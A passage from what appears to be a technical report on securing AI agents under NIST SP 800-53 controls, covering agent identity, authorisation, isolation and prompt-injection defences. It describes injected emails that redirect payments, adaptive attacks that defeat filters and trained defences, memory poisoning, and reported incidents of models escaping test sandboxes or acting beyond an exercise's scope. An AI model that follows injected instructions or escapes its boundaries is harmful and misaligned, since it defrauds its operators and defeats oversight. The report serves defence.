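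The SPIFFE credential also identifies only the program that runs the loop. The model may run in another firm's data centre and the standing instructions may sit in a database, so someone could change both without affecting the credential. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents with the same model but different contexts can behave very differently, and that there is no standard way to express this difference in an identity. An attacker could therefore reuse a trusted agent's identity in a context that nobody has vetted.

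SpruceID, an identity company, suggested to NIST that an agent's identity should persist and stay tied to its owner, while its permissions should be temporary and specific to a task. That seems right for record-keeping, since an agent's history would be hard to follow if it got a new identity after every edit to its instructions. The company running the purchasing agent could keep one identifier for it, record the versions of its model, instructions and tools alongside, and withhold new tokens after a change until the owner approves it. These checks would still miss changes during a run, because each email the agent reads alters its context.

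### The intersection rule

In the fourth step above, the token server determines how much authority to grant. A sound rule is that an agent's effective authority is the intersection of three sets: what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task requires.

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

An action is allowed only if it belongs to all three. For the purchasing agent working for the finance manager, the sets might look like this:

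| Action | Manager (*U*) | Agent (*A*) | Task (*T*) | Effective authority (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier contracts | All | All | Suppliers in this batch | Suppliers in this batch |
| Pay a registered supplier | Up to €50,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €5,000 | Up to €5,000 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a clerk who may pay at most €1,000 starts the same run, the payment limit falls to €1,000. If the formula left out the user's permissions, the clerk could spend €5,000 by asking the agent to do it, which is the confused deputy problem.

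Now suppose the purchasing agent calls a sub-agent to compare an invoice with its contract. The legal department uses the same sub-agent, so its own permissions cover every contract, including confidential merger agreements. The sub-agent's effective authority is the intersection of the purchasing agent's effective authority, its own permissions and the grant for the subtask:

*E*₂ = *E* ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*₂

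If the subtask concerns one supplier, the sub-agent can read only that supplier's contract. It cannot open the merger agreements, which are outside *E*, although it could when working for a lawyer. It cannot pay anyone, because payment is outside *A*₂. The OpenID Foundation likewise recommends that privileges shrink at each handover in a chain of agents, so that no agent has broader authority than whoever called it.

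An overnight run has no user, so the company has to decide whose permissions the rule should use instead. One sensible choice is those of the person who approved the standing task, with a low limit. The rule can also be too strict. An employee may ask a payroll agent for a payslip without having access to the payroll database, and applying the intersection literally would block the request. The company can solve this by giving employees a narrow right of their own, such as "obtain my payslip".

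Intersections also limit only one action at a time. Twenty payments of €4,900 would each satisfy a €5,000 limit, so the payment service must also keep a running total. Information adds up in the same way. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent compiled from many sources.

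### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

Booth and colleagues' draft, published in February, is a concept paper for a demonstration project in which NIST would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The paper lists existing standards to try, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems.

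Booth and colleagues also asked readers basic questions: what information an agent's identity needs to contain, whether that identity should stay fixed or change with the task, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action. By NIST's count, the paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

The August post, which drew on those comments, argues that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes, such as shared logins, permanent keys and broad access, and that existing standards already address much of this. The argument is convincing for agents inside a company, since every step of the €4,200 payment uses an existing specification. NIST is more cautious about agents that consumers bring to a business. The business has little control over such an agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent from its user.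 Work on credentials that would link an agent to its user is at an early stage. The August post promised principles for durable agent design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

Official practice lags behind the guidance. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that no standards body had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026.

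### SentinelAgent's checks and test results

Patil's SentinelAgent, whose control mappings came up earlier, is an attempt to enforce shrinking authority along a whole chain of agents. Agents in this system cannot issue their own tokens. A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, issues them all. When one agent wants to hand work to another, the service checks that:

- the receiving agent is in its register;
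- the requested authority lies within the first agent's authority;
- the description of the subtask fits the user's original goal;
- every security policy attached to the original request still holds;
- the first agent's token has not expired.

The service then signs a token containing the new agent's permissions, a list of permitted tool calls and a hash of the previous token. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Because the hashes link the tokens, an auditor can trace an action back to the user and detect tampering. While the agent works, a proxy blocks any call that is not on the list, and a validator blocks any result of a type the token does not permit. High-risk actions, including financial transactions, need fresh authorisation each time. For medium-risk actions, agents check for revoked tokens only at intervals and may continue for one interval after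 a revocation.

Patil tested the system on a benchmark of 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 legitimate work. The proxy alone stopped 130 attacks and the validator stopped the other 20, and neither blocked any legitimate work. The check on the subtask's description, which used an off-the-shelf language model, caught 20 attacks that the proxy would have stopped anyway, so Patil values it for stopping some attacks early. Patil also reports that a retrained version caught 88.3% of the benchmark's attacks, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure was probably carried over from the separate training data.

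The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and concedes that each category of attack was built for one of the checks to catch. The system also stopped every attack in further tests, which used altered file paths, replayed tokens and requests written by a live language model. Patil calls one of these test teams independent but names no outside testers. An automated check of the design explored 2.7 million possible states and found no violation of the six rule-based properties. This is decent evidence that the rules are consistent, but the check examined a formal description of the design, not the program of about 350 lines that enforces the rules.

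Patil acknowledges that an attack succeeds if it uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of result and has an innocent description. The system also does not protect against two agents that collude through a hidden channel.

### Delegation between organisations

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a carrier's agent whether the goods arrived, and the carrier's agent asks an agent at an independent warehouse. The warehouse has to find out who started the request, whether each agent had the right to pass it on, and whether anyone has since withdrawn that right.

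OAuth's token exchange can record the chain by listing earlier actors inside the token. But the specification treats those entries as information only and requires the receiving service to base its decision on the subject and the current actor. The warehouse could see that the purchasing agent was involved, but under the standard it could not use that fact in its decision. In current systems, the warehouse may not see the purchasing agent at all, because the last service in a chain may see only the last agent, according to the OpenID Foundation.

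The warehouse also has to decide whose signatures to accept. Companies now mostly use hand-made lists of approved partners, which the OpenID Foundation expects to fail as the number of partners grows. It recommends shared, signed records of who may vouch for whom, and offers its own OpenID Federation standard as an example. The foundation has an interest in promoting that standard, but any alternative would also have to establish who may vouch for whom. Even a perfect record would show the warehouse only that the carrier had vouched for its agent, not how carefully the carrier had checked it.

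SentinelAgent avoids the question by having everyone trust one service. Three competing companies would have to agree on who runs it, and an attacker who took it over could authorise anything. The prototype also signs tokens with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and verify a signature. Each company would either need a key that also let it forge tokens or have to ask the central service to verify every token. A production version could use public-key signatures instead. Patil simulated a version in which two of three copies of the service must sign. It kept working when one copy failed, but the companies would still have to agree on who runs the copies.

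Recognising a legitimate outside agent remains an unsolved problem. The Better Identity Coalition told NIST that websites' bot detection is designed to block automation and cannot confirm that a real customer sent the bot, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's initial project.

For these reasons, multi-step delegation between organisations is still research-grade. Patil's benchmark covers 13 areas of government work, but the experiments ran on a single computer with no second organisation involved. To produce operational evidence, several organisations would have to run such a chain for months while outsiders attacked it, and measure how many unauthorised requests got through and how long revocations took to reach every partner. Until someone has done that, the company can keep delegated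 authority within its own systems. Its agent can send the carrier an ordinary enquiry under the company's account, without passing on the manager's authority, and check the reply before relying on it.

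## Least privilege and isolation

Once a company's systems can identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf, other controls have to limit what the agent can reach. Six controls in SP 800-53 provide most of these limits. Four apply to agents directly, while least privilege and separation of duties need to be reinterpreted.

| Control | What it requires | Verdict | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
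| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the authorisations that the organisation has approved | Applies directly | The contract store blocks requests for personnel files |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide duties so that no individual controls a whole process | Needs reinterpretation | The company must decide what makes two agents separate |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Needs reinterpretation | The company must decide in advance what the task needs |
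| CM-7, least functionality | Provide only essential functions and restrict the rest | Applies directly | The harness offers four tools and no others |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's edges | Applies directly | The agent's server can contact only listed addresses |
| SC-39, process isolation | Run each process in its own separate domain | Applies directly | The agent's program can't read another program's memory |

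Least privilege and isolation carry over better than most controls because they work the same way whatever the model outputs. They are also easier to test. For example, an assessor can send a forbidden payment straight to the payment service without running the model. If the service rejects it, that is good evidence that it will reject the same payment from an agent later.

Nobody can test an agent's own decisions that thoroughly, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), submitted to NIST on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The paper adds that two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks, depending on what each is allowed to do and how well its owner has isolated it.

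Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the comments to NIST recommended least privilege, isolation and controls on agents while they run more often than any other combination. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others also wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Some of these firms sell such layers, but the advice is sound, since a model that an attacker has manipulated can't be relied on to stop.

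### What a task needs

AC-6 covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users themselves, so an agent fits its wording. Deciding what a task needs is harder. A company can list what an agent needs to pay invoices, but not what a general assistant needs when staff use it for everything from planning trips to reconciling accounts. Anthropic accepts that a general assistant needs broader access and that other layers must then provide more of the security.

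A general agent could instead start with very little access and gain more as the work requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. A fixed rule or a person should decide whether each request for more access is justified, because if the agent's own explanation is enough, an attacker who deceives the agent can get the access too.

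Often an agent has excess access simply because an organisation granted more than the task required. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an update agent write anywhere in the file system so it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Installing patches never required access to those logs, so applying AC-6 as ordinarily read would have prevented the deletion.

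CM-7 (least functionality) works well for the purchasing agent because each of its four tools does one kind of thing. But many other agents have a tool that runs code or controls a web browser. A short tool list offers little protection if one of the tools can run any command, so the limits on such an agent have to come mainly from its environment.

### Judging one payment

Some systems check permissions when an agent starts and then reuse the result. The agencies describe a customer support agent whose owner gave a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using the stored permission decisions while it calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

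AC-3 requires the system to enforce access decisions but doesn't specify how often it must reconsider them. AC-24 requires the organisation to apply its access decisions to each request. NIST doesn't include AC-24 in its baselines at any impact level, so the organisation has to add it.

The agencies recommend a central *policy decision point*, a program that judges every request against the organisation's rules. A separate *policy enforcement point* stands in front of the resource and carries out the decision. For the €4,200 invoice, they could work like this:

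1. The model asks to pay €4,200 and gives the supplier's name, a bank account and an invoice number.
2. The harness sends the call to a gateway in front of the payment service. The gateway is the enforcement point. It holds the call and sends the details, with the agent's token, to the decision point.
3. The decision point looks up the supplier's registered account, whether anyone has already paid this invoice, and how much the agent has paid out today.
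4. It compares the request with the rules. The account matches the register, the amount is under the token's €5,000 limit, the invoice is unpaid, and the day's total would stay below a €20,000 ceiling.
5. It approves this exact call. If the harness changes the account or the amount, it needs a new decision.
6. The gateway releases the payment and updates the day's total.

Small changes to the request would produce different results:

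| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The account comes from an email about "new bank details" | Deny | It differs from the registered account |
| The amount is €7,500 | Refer to the manager | It exceeds the limit |
| The agent submits the invoice twice | Deny the second | The company has already paid it |
| The goods never arrived | Approve | No rule mentions delivery |

A rule that only listed permitted tools would have approved all four, because each is a call to the payment tool. The company therefore has to limit the tool's arguments, such as the payee and the amount, as well as access to the tool. Hayum and colleagues mention an online purchasing agent that a malicious web page persuades to accept grossly inflated prices. The payee might be genuine, so the useful limit would be on the price. Anthropic notes that the protocols connecting agents to tools support such fine-grained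 limits unevenly, so the company may have to build some of them into its own gateway.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If the decision point accepts the agent's statement that the invoice matches a contract, a deceived agent can get approval by repeating a false claim from an email. The decision point should instead take its facts from company records that the agent cannot edit. The company could catch the missing goods by having the decision point also check the warehouse's delivery log.

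If the decision point is unavailable, the gateway should block the payment. The agencies similarly recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. Their guidance doesn't report results from organisations that check every call, so the case for doing this with agents is based on argument and experience with conventional systems.

### The confused deputy

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker used a compromised tool to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also use the term "confused deputy" for a low-privileged user who persuades a powerful agent to do something the user couldn't do directly, and this attack needs different defences from one that uses a compromised tool.

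The intersection rule stops the low-privileged user from gaining privileges through the agent, because the agent can then do no more than the user could. The SP 800-53 control enhancement AC-6(8) has much the same effect. It prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, but the baselines don't include it.

The intersection rule gives much less protection against a compromised tool. Suppose the finance manager starts a run and the contract search tool, which an attacker now controls, returns a false instruction to pay someone. The run has the manager's authority, which includes making payments, so the company has to rely on tighter limits on the agent itself, such as read-only access to contracts and payments to registered accounts only.

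A later review of the agent's permissions would also have helped, because a reviewer could have asked why an agent that handles approvals also needed to edit contracts. The moderate baseline already requires periodic reviews under AC-6(7).

Other agents in the scenario trusted the procurement agent's output implicitly, which makes the damage harder to contain. If the purchasing agent checked invoices against contracts that the attacker had changed, a fraudulent invoice would match its contract. A policy decision point that read the same contracts would approve it too. Write access to contracts is therefore almost as sensitive as access to payments, although it may look harmless on a list of permissions.

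### Dividing work between agents

AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals. For agents, the agencies suggest separating roles and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Separate roles are much easier to assess than separate approvals.

The company could split permissions between two agents. One would read supplier email but have no payment tool, and the other would order payments but never see the email. The reading agent would pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Both could run on the same model, because an attacker who deceived the reading agent could change only those three fields. An assessor could confirm the separation by checking each agent's access.

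Separate judgement is harder to establish. Suppose each of two agents would approve 10% of false invoices. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same false invoice only 1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be 10%, so the second agent would add nothing. To find out where a real pair falls between those figures, the company would have to test both agents on the same false invoices and count how many both approve.

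Anthropic warns that a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's report more than raw data from outside, so an attacker's text can gain authority as it moves up the chain. This could happen if the reader sends the paying agent a free-text summary. Passing three fixed fields instead avoids most of the problem, although the payment service still has to check their values.

### Permissions that combine

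Carefully chosen permissions can still allow what the company meant to prevent, because another tool may have the same effect as the one it withheld. In Anthropic's calendar example, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a one-to-one meeting. If its owner withheld email to stop it from messaging people, a better restriction would cover every tool that can carry text to another person. For the purchasing agent, that includes bank payments, which can carry text in the reference field.

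Anthropic's salary example is harder because no single action has a forbidden effect. The agent reads only documents it is allowed to read, but together they reveal what people earn. Database specialists call this the inference problem, which long predates AI agents. A curious employee with the same access could also work out the salaries, but an agent can do it faster and might do it while answering a question that nobody meant as a request for salaries.

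A policy decision point that evaluates calls one at a time would approve every step in both examples. Reviewing combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical, because an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The company can still break up the most dangerous combinations. It could move offer letters out of shared storage, or block an agent with access to staff costs from sending messages outside the finance department.

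Both measures are ordinary uses of AC-6 once somebody has thought of the combination. The older controls have no established counterpart to the requirement to prevent combinations that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic points out that agents are useful because they find routes the user did not spell out. The problem will therefore probably grow as models improve, even if they get no new permissions.

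### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

SC-39 is easy to satisfy as written, because any modern operating system already gives each process its own memory. But one harness process may serve many employees at once, and SC-39 would not keep text from one person's session out of another's. Anthropic recommends isolating each session's context and memory as well. The company also has to decide which files the agent's program can open and which machines it can contact.

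| Limit | How it works | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives a program its own view of files and processes, but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system | A flaw in the shared kernel can expose the whole machine | Little extra memory or delay |
| Virtual machine | Gives a program a complete operating system with its own kernel | A flaw in the software that separates the virtual machines | More memory and usually a slower start |
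| Network allowlist | Blocks traffic to every address that is not on a list | Misuse of a listed address | Staff have to keep the list current |

Containers and virtual machines protect the host and its other programs, while an allowlist limits where data can go. An agent often needs both. OpenAI, for example, runs the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in an isolated container with network access off by default.

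Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommends virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. This is sensible for coding agents, which routinely run programs they have just written or downloaded. The purchasing agent runs no code of its own, so a well-configured container is probably enough.

The network allowlist matters more for the purchasing agent. The agent needs to reach only the mail server, the contract store, the payment service and the company that hosts the model. Anthropic recommends particular attention to outbound traffic because data leaves the system that way. But the allowlist would not stop the agent from emailing a confidential contract to an outsider, because the message would go through the company's own mail server. The company also needs a rule about who can receive the agent's email, and the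 mail tool has to enforce it.

The agencies add that high-risk agents should run in separate domains. This would have helped in the customer support scenario, where the attacker moved easily from one agent to the next. They also say that no agent should be able to write to logs, which would have saved the firewall logs.

### How well isolation has held

Cloud companies have used virtual machines for years to run competing customers' software on the same hardware. Attackers have looked for ways to get from one virtual machine into another and have occasionally found flaws, but the isolation has held up well enough for much of the economy to rely on it. The record for isolating AI agents is shorter and includes some serious failures.

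Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake connected tests that were meant to be offline to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that was actually isolated, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

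These were security tests, in which models try to break into systems, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. The incidents are therefore no guide to how often an invoice agent would escape from its container, but they show that a company shouldn't assume a boundary works just because somebody configured it. Anthropic found its first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past tests. The company with the purchasing agent can check its boundary more directly by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the agent's container and repeating the test after every change.

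In another case with no network boundary, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

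Newer models may be less likely to escape a sandbox. Anthropic reported fewer escapes by Claude Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But that result applies to one version of one model. If a company relied on it instead of on limits outside the model, its security could change whenever its supplier switched versions.

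### What the limits cost

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. If the purchasing agent can pay only registered suppliers, the first invoice from a new supplier has to wait for a person. The agent can't look up a company's registration if it has no access to the open web. A contract search restricted to one supplier's name may miss an agreement signed by the supplier's parent company.

Anthropic describes restricting an agent as a trade-off between security and capability, but its filing to NIST doesn't measure how much capability is lost. A company whose agent pays invoices could measure this by running last quarter's invoices through the proposed rules, with payments switched off, and counting how many legitimate ones the rules block. The rules might block 2%, which the finance team could handle by hand, or 30%, in which case the agent might not be worth running.

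Tighter limits can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic argues that an agent inside a secure perimeter can work more freely because people don't have to approve each step. For instance, a coding agent in a virtual machine without network access can try a risky change, and if the change fails, the machine can be discarded. The purchasing agent benefits less because its job consists of actions in the outside world.

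When a call is blocked, the rejection goes back into the agent's context like any other result, and the model may respond by looking for another route, as it might have done in the calendar example. The harness could therefore end the run after a few rejections and pass the case to a person.

Some limits only delay an agent's work. Hayum and colleagues rate reversible actions, such as drafting an email, as less risky than transferring funds. The company could make its payments easier to undo by holding them until the end of the day, so that someone in finance has time to cancel them. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer for their money, but the agent could handle the same invoices as before.

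## Untrusted input and prompt injection

Permissions and isolation limit what an agent can do after someone has deceived it. Two other controls in SP 800-53 deal with the deceptive text itself. SI-10 (information input validation) requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, and AC-4 (information flow enforcement) requires it to enforce rules about which information may go where. NIST's moderate baseline includes both, so the company with the purchasing agent probably runs them already. Both need reinterpretation for an agent, because a valid email can carry an attack and a model mixes together everything it reads.

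### Input validation for databases and for models

Validating an input means checking it against a definition of what is acceptable. For example, an invoice amount must be a positive number, and a bank account number must pass its checksum. SI-10 applies directly to fields like these, whether a person or an agent fills them in.

Databases also once had a serious injection problem. Most take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the contract store has a search form, and its programmer builds each command by pasting the user's text between two quotation marks. A user who types a quotation mark ends the search term early, and the database may run the rest of the text as a command. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter a whole database.

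The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the search term separately. The database parses the command before it reads the term, so it can treat the term only as something to search for. This stops even new attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them. SP 800-53 covers the fix in an optional enhancement, SI-10(6), which calls on organisations to prevent injections of untrusted data.

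Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The harness can use markers to label the supplier's email as data, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the email as data.

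David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the caller's authority, but they can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful. David C advises against using a model where the remaining risk is intolerable. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026.

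The email about new bank details would pass almost any validity check. Its length and characters are normal, and it may come from the supplier's real address. The claim might be true, since suppliers do change banks, so a filter that blocked every such message would block honest suppliers. A filter that blocked particular phrases would fail as soon as an attacker reworded them.

One workable way to apply SI-10 is to validate structured fields as before and treat free text as untrusted, however many checks it has passed. The policy decision point then checks the resulting tool calls, as it did for the €4,200 payment. SI-10 also leaves each organisation to list the inputs it will check. The purchasing agent's list should include email, contracts (because suppliers write parts of them), and the results of any tool that an outsider might control.

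The company also needs names for the attacks it wants to stop. NIST published a new draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to mitigate them. According to the OECD, the 2025 edition already covered indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. NIST's overlay team builds on the taxonomy, so these categories may well shape the overlay for agents.

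### Training, markers and filters

Many defences let the model choose actions but try to make it less likely to follow injected instructions. Developers can train a model to rank instructions, so that the company's standing instructions outrank the user's request and both outrank anything in an email. The harness can mark or repeat trusted text. A separate filter, usually a smaller model, can screen the model's inputs or outputs.

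Such defences often look good against known attacks and much worse against new ones, as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent doing a legitimate task meets an attack in the data it reads. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

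CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. The testers developed the attacks on one group of office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's agent to hijack it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences, ten of them against prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team used automated methods that tried an attack, scored the result and revised the wording. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results for the automated attacks on four kinds of defence.

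| Defence | How it works | Example | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | The harness marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | A separate model flags suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Second run | The harness repeats the run with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any tool call that appears in both | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

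Before the adaptive attacks, Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of attacks and Meta SecAlign 2%. Under the adaptive attacks, three of the four filters let through more than 90%. PIGuard, the fourth, let through fewer, but that doesn't prove it is the best of them, because the team used different benchmarks for different defences. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

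These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their search program had access to the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. A fraudster might lack these advantages. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary fraudulent email would get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which is a reasonable case for running one, provided nobody relies on it to protect payments.

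### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and beat every model at least once.

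The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-calling agents, such as the purchasing agent, were the most vulnerable type at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concluded that buyers should compare the security of models directly.

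These rates could overstate or understate the company's risk. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But the competition didn't count most attacks that the agent's reply revealed, and the company would lose money even if the agent openly reported a fraudulent payment. Most of the models ran with reasoning mode switched off. In a later replay of successful attacks, 35% worked on one model, Kimi K2, without reasoning and 30% with it.

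The replay also suggests that newer models resist old attacks better. Of the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. All the leading developers have released newer models since then, so the competition's exact figures are dated. The company should ask for results on the version it plans to use, from testers who wrote new attacks for that version.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more injection attacks had made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain thousands of slight variations of one attack, which teach a model little about new attacks.

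When several agents work together, checks between them can help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents and found that an attacker could push four of them beyond their assigned roles, despite their instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. Adding a program that cleaned every message entering or leaving an agent cut the success rate of indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. That is a large improvement for a fairly simple measure, but 9.5% is still far too high for an agent that can make payments.

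Attacks that develop slowly are harder to assess. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps notes on its suppliers, and an infected email leads it to record a false account number as confirmed. The agent might not use that note until weeks later, when the email is gone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks spread across sessions, so an agent that does well in single-session tests could still be vulnerable to them. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, so some of the survey's more detailed counts may be off. One attack in the survey planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate.

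There is little public data on how often criminals attack agents through prompt injection. In March 2026, Anthropic told NIST that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware, but that it expected this to change. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

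### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability *P* of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 1% success rate, the probability of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success is about 63%. The table gives results for other rates, including the lowest and highest from the 2026 competition.

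| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would have predicted almost 100%. The gap probably arises because 57% was an average over very different tasks. If the attacks worked fairly often for four tasks and never for the fifth, 25 attempts would bring the average to about 80%, and more attempts would barely change it.

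The competition data suggest that success rates also vary a lot between attack texts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although only 0.5% of all attempts on the strongest model had succeeded. Resending a failed email will therefore work less often than the formula predicts, but an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it, perhaps against every company with the same agent.

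Detecting failed attempts reduces an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding through repetition. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the company detects one in ten failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker when it does. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most about 9%, however many emails they send. This limit holds only if the attacker can't return under another name.

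### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A different approach is to assume that an infected email will fool whichever model reads it, and to design the system so that this model can do little. AC-4 already contains the basic idea in an optional enhancement, AC-4(1), which has systems label information and use the labels to decide where it may go. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) traces such designs for agents back to classic work in computer security, including the reference monitor, a small program that checks every access and that other programs can't bypass.

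Labels are straightforward in conventional software, where the label on an account number goes with it when a program copies it from one field to another. A model draws on its whole context for each answer, so nobody can tell which words came from which source. It is therefore safest to treat everything a model writes as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text in its context. David C relays a similar rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes.

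Applied strictly, this rule would stop the purchasing agent as soon as it opened its first email, because no supplier has the right to order payments from the company's account. The agent can do its job only if one component reads the email and another decides what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a set of design patterns for this in 2025. Four of them are:

| Pattern | How it works | What an infected email can still affect |
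|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | No choice of action, since the model never reads the email |
| Plan, then execute | The model settles its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The details of those calls, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each document and gives an answer in a fixed format | The answer about that document |
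| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and another model, which never sees that text, chooses the actions | The values that the first model extracts |

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, extends the dual-model pattern. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, describes CaMeL as separating the flow of data from the flow of control. The related systems FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to an agent's data and enforce rules based on those labels.

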